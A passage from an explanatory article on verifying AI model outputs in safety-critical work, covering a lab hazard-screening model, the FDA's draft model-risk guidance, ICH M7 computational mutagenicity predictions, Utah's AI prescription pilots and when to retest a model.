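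A random sample would be a poor substitute. If the officer read a tenth of the cleared plans, the sample would have only a 19% chance of including at least one of the 2 hazardous ones.

### The objection that checking removes the benefit

A model can save time even if a person has to check every answer, as long as checking is sufficiently faster than doing the work. Suppose a chemist needs 60 minutes to write a procedure. If she can check a model's draft in 20 minutes and has to rewrite one draft in ten from scratch, she spends 26 minutes on average and saves more than half her time. If the check takes 55 minutes, she spends 61 on average, which is longer than writing the procedure herself. Scientists who report saving time with AI already spend part of the time they save on checking.

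The benefit can also be fewer errors. Using the model as a second reader doesn't reduce how much the safety officer has to read, but it cuts the number of hazardous plans that go ahead from 5 a year to about 2.

A stronger version of the objection is that people can't check well when errors are very rare. The officer would find a hazard in about one of every 430 cleared plans, and it is hard to stay alert at that rate. If boredom lowered the share of hazards caught from 80% to 30%, the cost per hazard found would rise from $27,000 to about $71,000. This is a good reason to read fewer cleared plans more carefully, starting with those where an error would do the most harm.

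If checking a model's answer takes as long as doing the work, and an unchecked error could kill someone, a laboratory shouldn't expect the model to save time on that task.

### Rules that already work this way

In its draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes similar reasoning for AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company would first state the question it wants to answer. It would then define the context of use, which is the model's exact role and any other evidence the company will use alongside it.

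Next, the company rates model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome of a wrong decision would be, including how likely that outcome is. Together they determine the model risk, and a higher risk calls for stricter tests. The FDA works through two hypothetical examples.

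| | Sending trial participants home after a dose | Checking how full vials are |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Predicts who has a low risk of a life-threatening reaction | Finds wrong volumes from images |
| Other evidence | None | The manufacturer measures a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The sample lowers the risk in the second example, but it protects against some errors better than others. If the model misreads a whole batch, measuring a few vials will reveal the error. If 1% of the vials in a batch are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 50, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including an underfilled one.

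By these definitions, the laboratory's model has high influence if the officer reads only flagged plans, because nothing else decides whether a cleared plan goes ahead. Its influence is much lower if the officer reads every plan and judges first. The consequence of a wrong decision is the same in both cases. The FDA suggests that a company whose tests fall short can reduce the model's influence in this way, by adding other evidence. The company can also test more rigorously, add safeguards, change the model or give up the use. If a person is part of the process, the FDA wants the company to test the person and the model together.

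The FDA sets no numerical limits, so companies and the agency have to agree on what counts as high or low. This lets them use the scheme where nobody can quantify harm, but two companies could rate the same model differently. The draft doesn't cover drug discovery, including the design of candidate proteins.

The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in July 2026, eighteen months after issuing it. That month, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the pace of the agency's AI plans was uncertain because the commissioner and other senior officials had left, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, a contact named on the draft, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was now leading the agency-wide work.

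An older rule lets computer predictions replace a laboratory test. The M7 guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, covers impurities in medicines that might damage DNA and cause cancer. A company can use an impurity's structure to predict whether it would cause mutations in the Ames test, a standard test on bacteria. The company must use two programs, one based on rules written by experts and the other on statistics from past tests. If neither finds a warning sign, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without running the Ames test. Experts can review the predictions, which is especially useful when the programs give different results or can't classify a molecule.

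As with the hazard screen, no routine test follows if both programs miss a mutagen, so it matters whether they make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of mutagens independently, both miss only 4%, but if they miss the same ones, the second program catches no more than the first. Acting on a warning from either program also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 15% of harmless impurities independently, together they flag 28%. The extra false alarms are tolerable because the company can resolve a warning with an Ames test or keep the impurity below a very low limit.

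A second language model may be too similar to the first to catch its mistakes. The five agents on Gamow Labs' LabBench, for example, largely failed on the same criteria. The chemistry laboratory might do better to combine its model with an ordinary program that looks up every pair of substances in a table of incompatible chemicals. The program could not assess an unusual apparatus, but it would catch nitric acid going into solvent waste however the chemist worded the plan.

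In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that reduces physician oversight of an AI system in stages. The system, from Nolla Health, writes initial prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm it can do.

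From the 101st patient, physicians review prescriptions later instead of approving them first, so a wrong prescription can reach the patient before a physician sees it, and the review mainly protects later patients. If physicians found no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 3%. If they found none in 500, it could still be about 0.6%. That record may be good enough for skin creams, but it would be weak evidence for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

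In Utah's earlier pilot, an AI system renews existing prescriptions. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, a physician reviews the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10%. Counting by class is sensible, because 250 correct renewals of blood pressure drugs are little evidence that the system will renew antidepressants correctly.

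Not everyone thought the safeguards were sufficient. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's permission lasts twelve months and isn't a state endorsement of its use of AI. A hospital elsewhere shouldn't take the permission as evidence that the system is reliable.

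### When to test again

A test result applies to the model, the questions and the way of working that the laboratory tested. If Nolla replaced its model after the 400th patient, for example, the reviews so far would mostly be evidence about the old one. The FDA's draft recommends that drug manufacturers plan for such changes by deciding what to measure, how often, and what should trigger a new test.

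The laboratory should retest whenever the model version changes, even if the new version scores higher on public benchmarks. It should ask its supplier to keep the current version in place until the tests have been rerun, and it should compare the two versions' results plan by plan. Suppose the old version missed 4 of the 100 hazardous plans and the new one misses 3, all of which the old version caught. The new version looks slightly better, but its misses may be in areas where the officers have learned to trust the model. The laboratory should also add some new hazardous plans each time, since repeatedly testing on the same 100 could let an unsafe version pass.

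The laboratory should test the model separately on new kinds of work. If it starts using hydrogen under pressure, and its test contained only 3 such plans, the 4% miss rate is almost no guide to how often the model will miss hazards in them. The officer should read all the hydrogen plans until the laboratory has collected enough of them to test the model. The number of misses also grows with the amount of hazardous work, even if the miss rate stays the same. If the number of hazardous plans doubles from 50 to 100 a year, the model will clear about 4 of them instead of 2.

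Changes to the workflow are easier to overlook, because the model stays the same. A new form might leave out a reagent's concentration, or a new scanner might blur the hazard symbols. A software update might change how the system passes on the model's verdict, which is how one of the systems in ChemTriage came to approve a plan its model had rejected. A new safety officer may also trust the model more than the previous one did.

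The laboratory can watch for changes it doesn't know about by counting flags. At 143 a year, it should expect about 12 a month, and a month with 3 or 25 would be good reason to investigate. This count doesn't include hazards the model misses, so the laboratory could also plant 10 known hazardous plans a month for the model, as it could for the officers. Over a year, a model that still misses 4% would miss about 5 of the 120, and one whose miss rate has risen to 12% would miss about 14.
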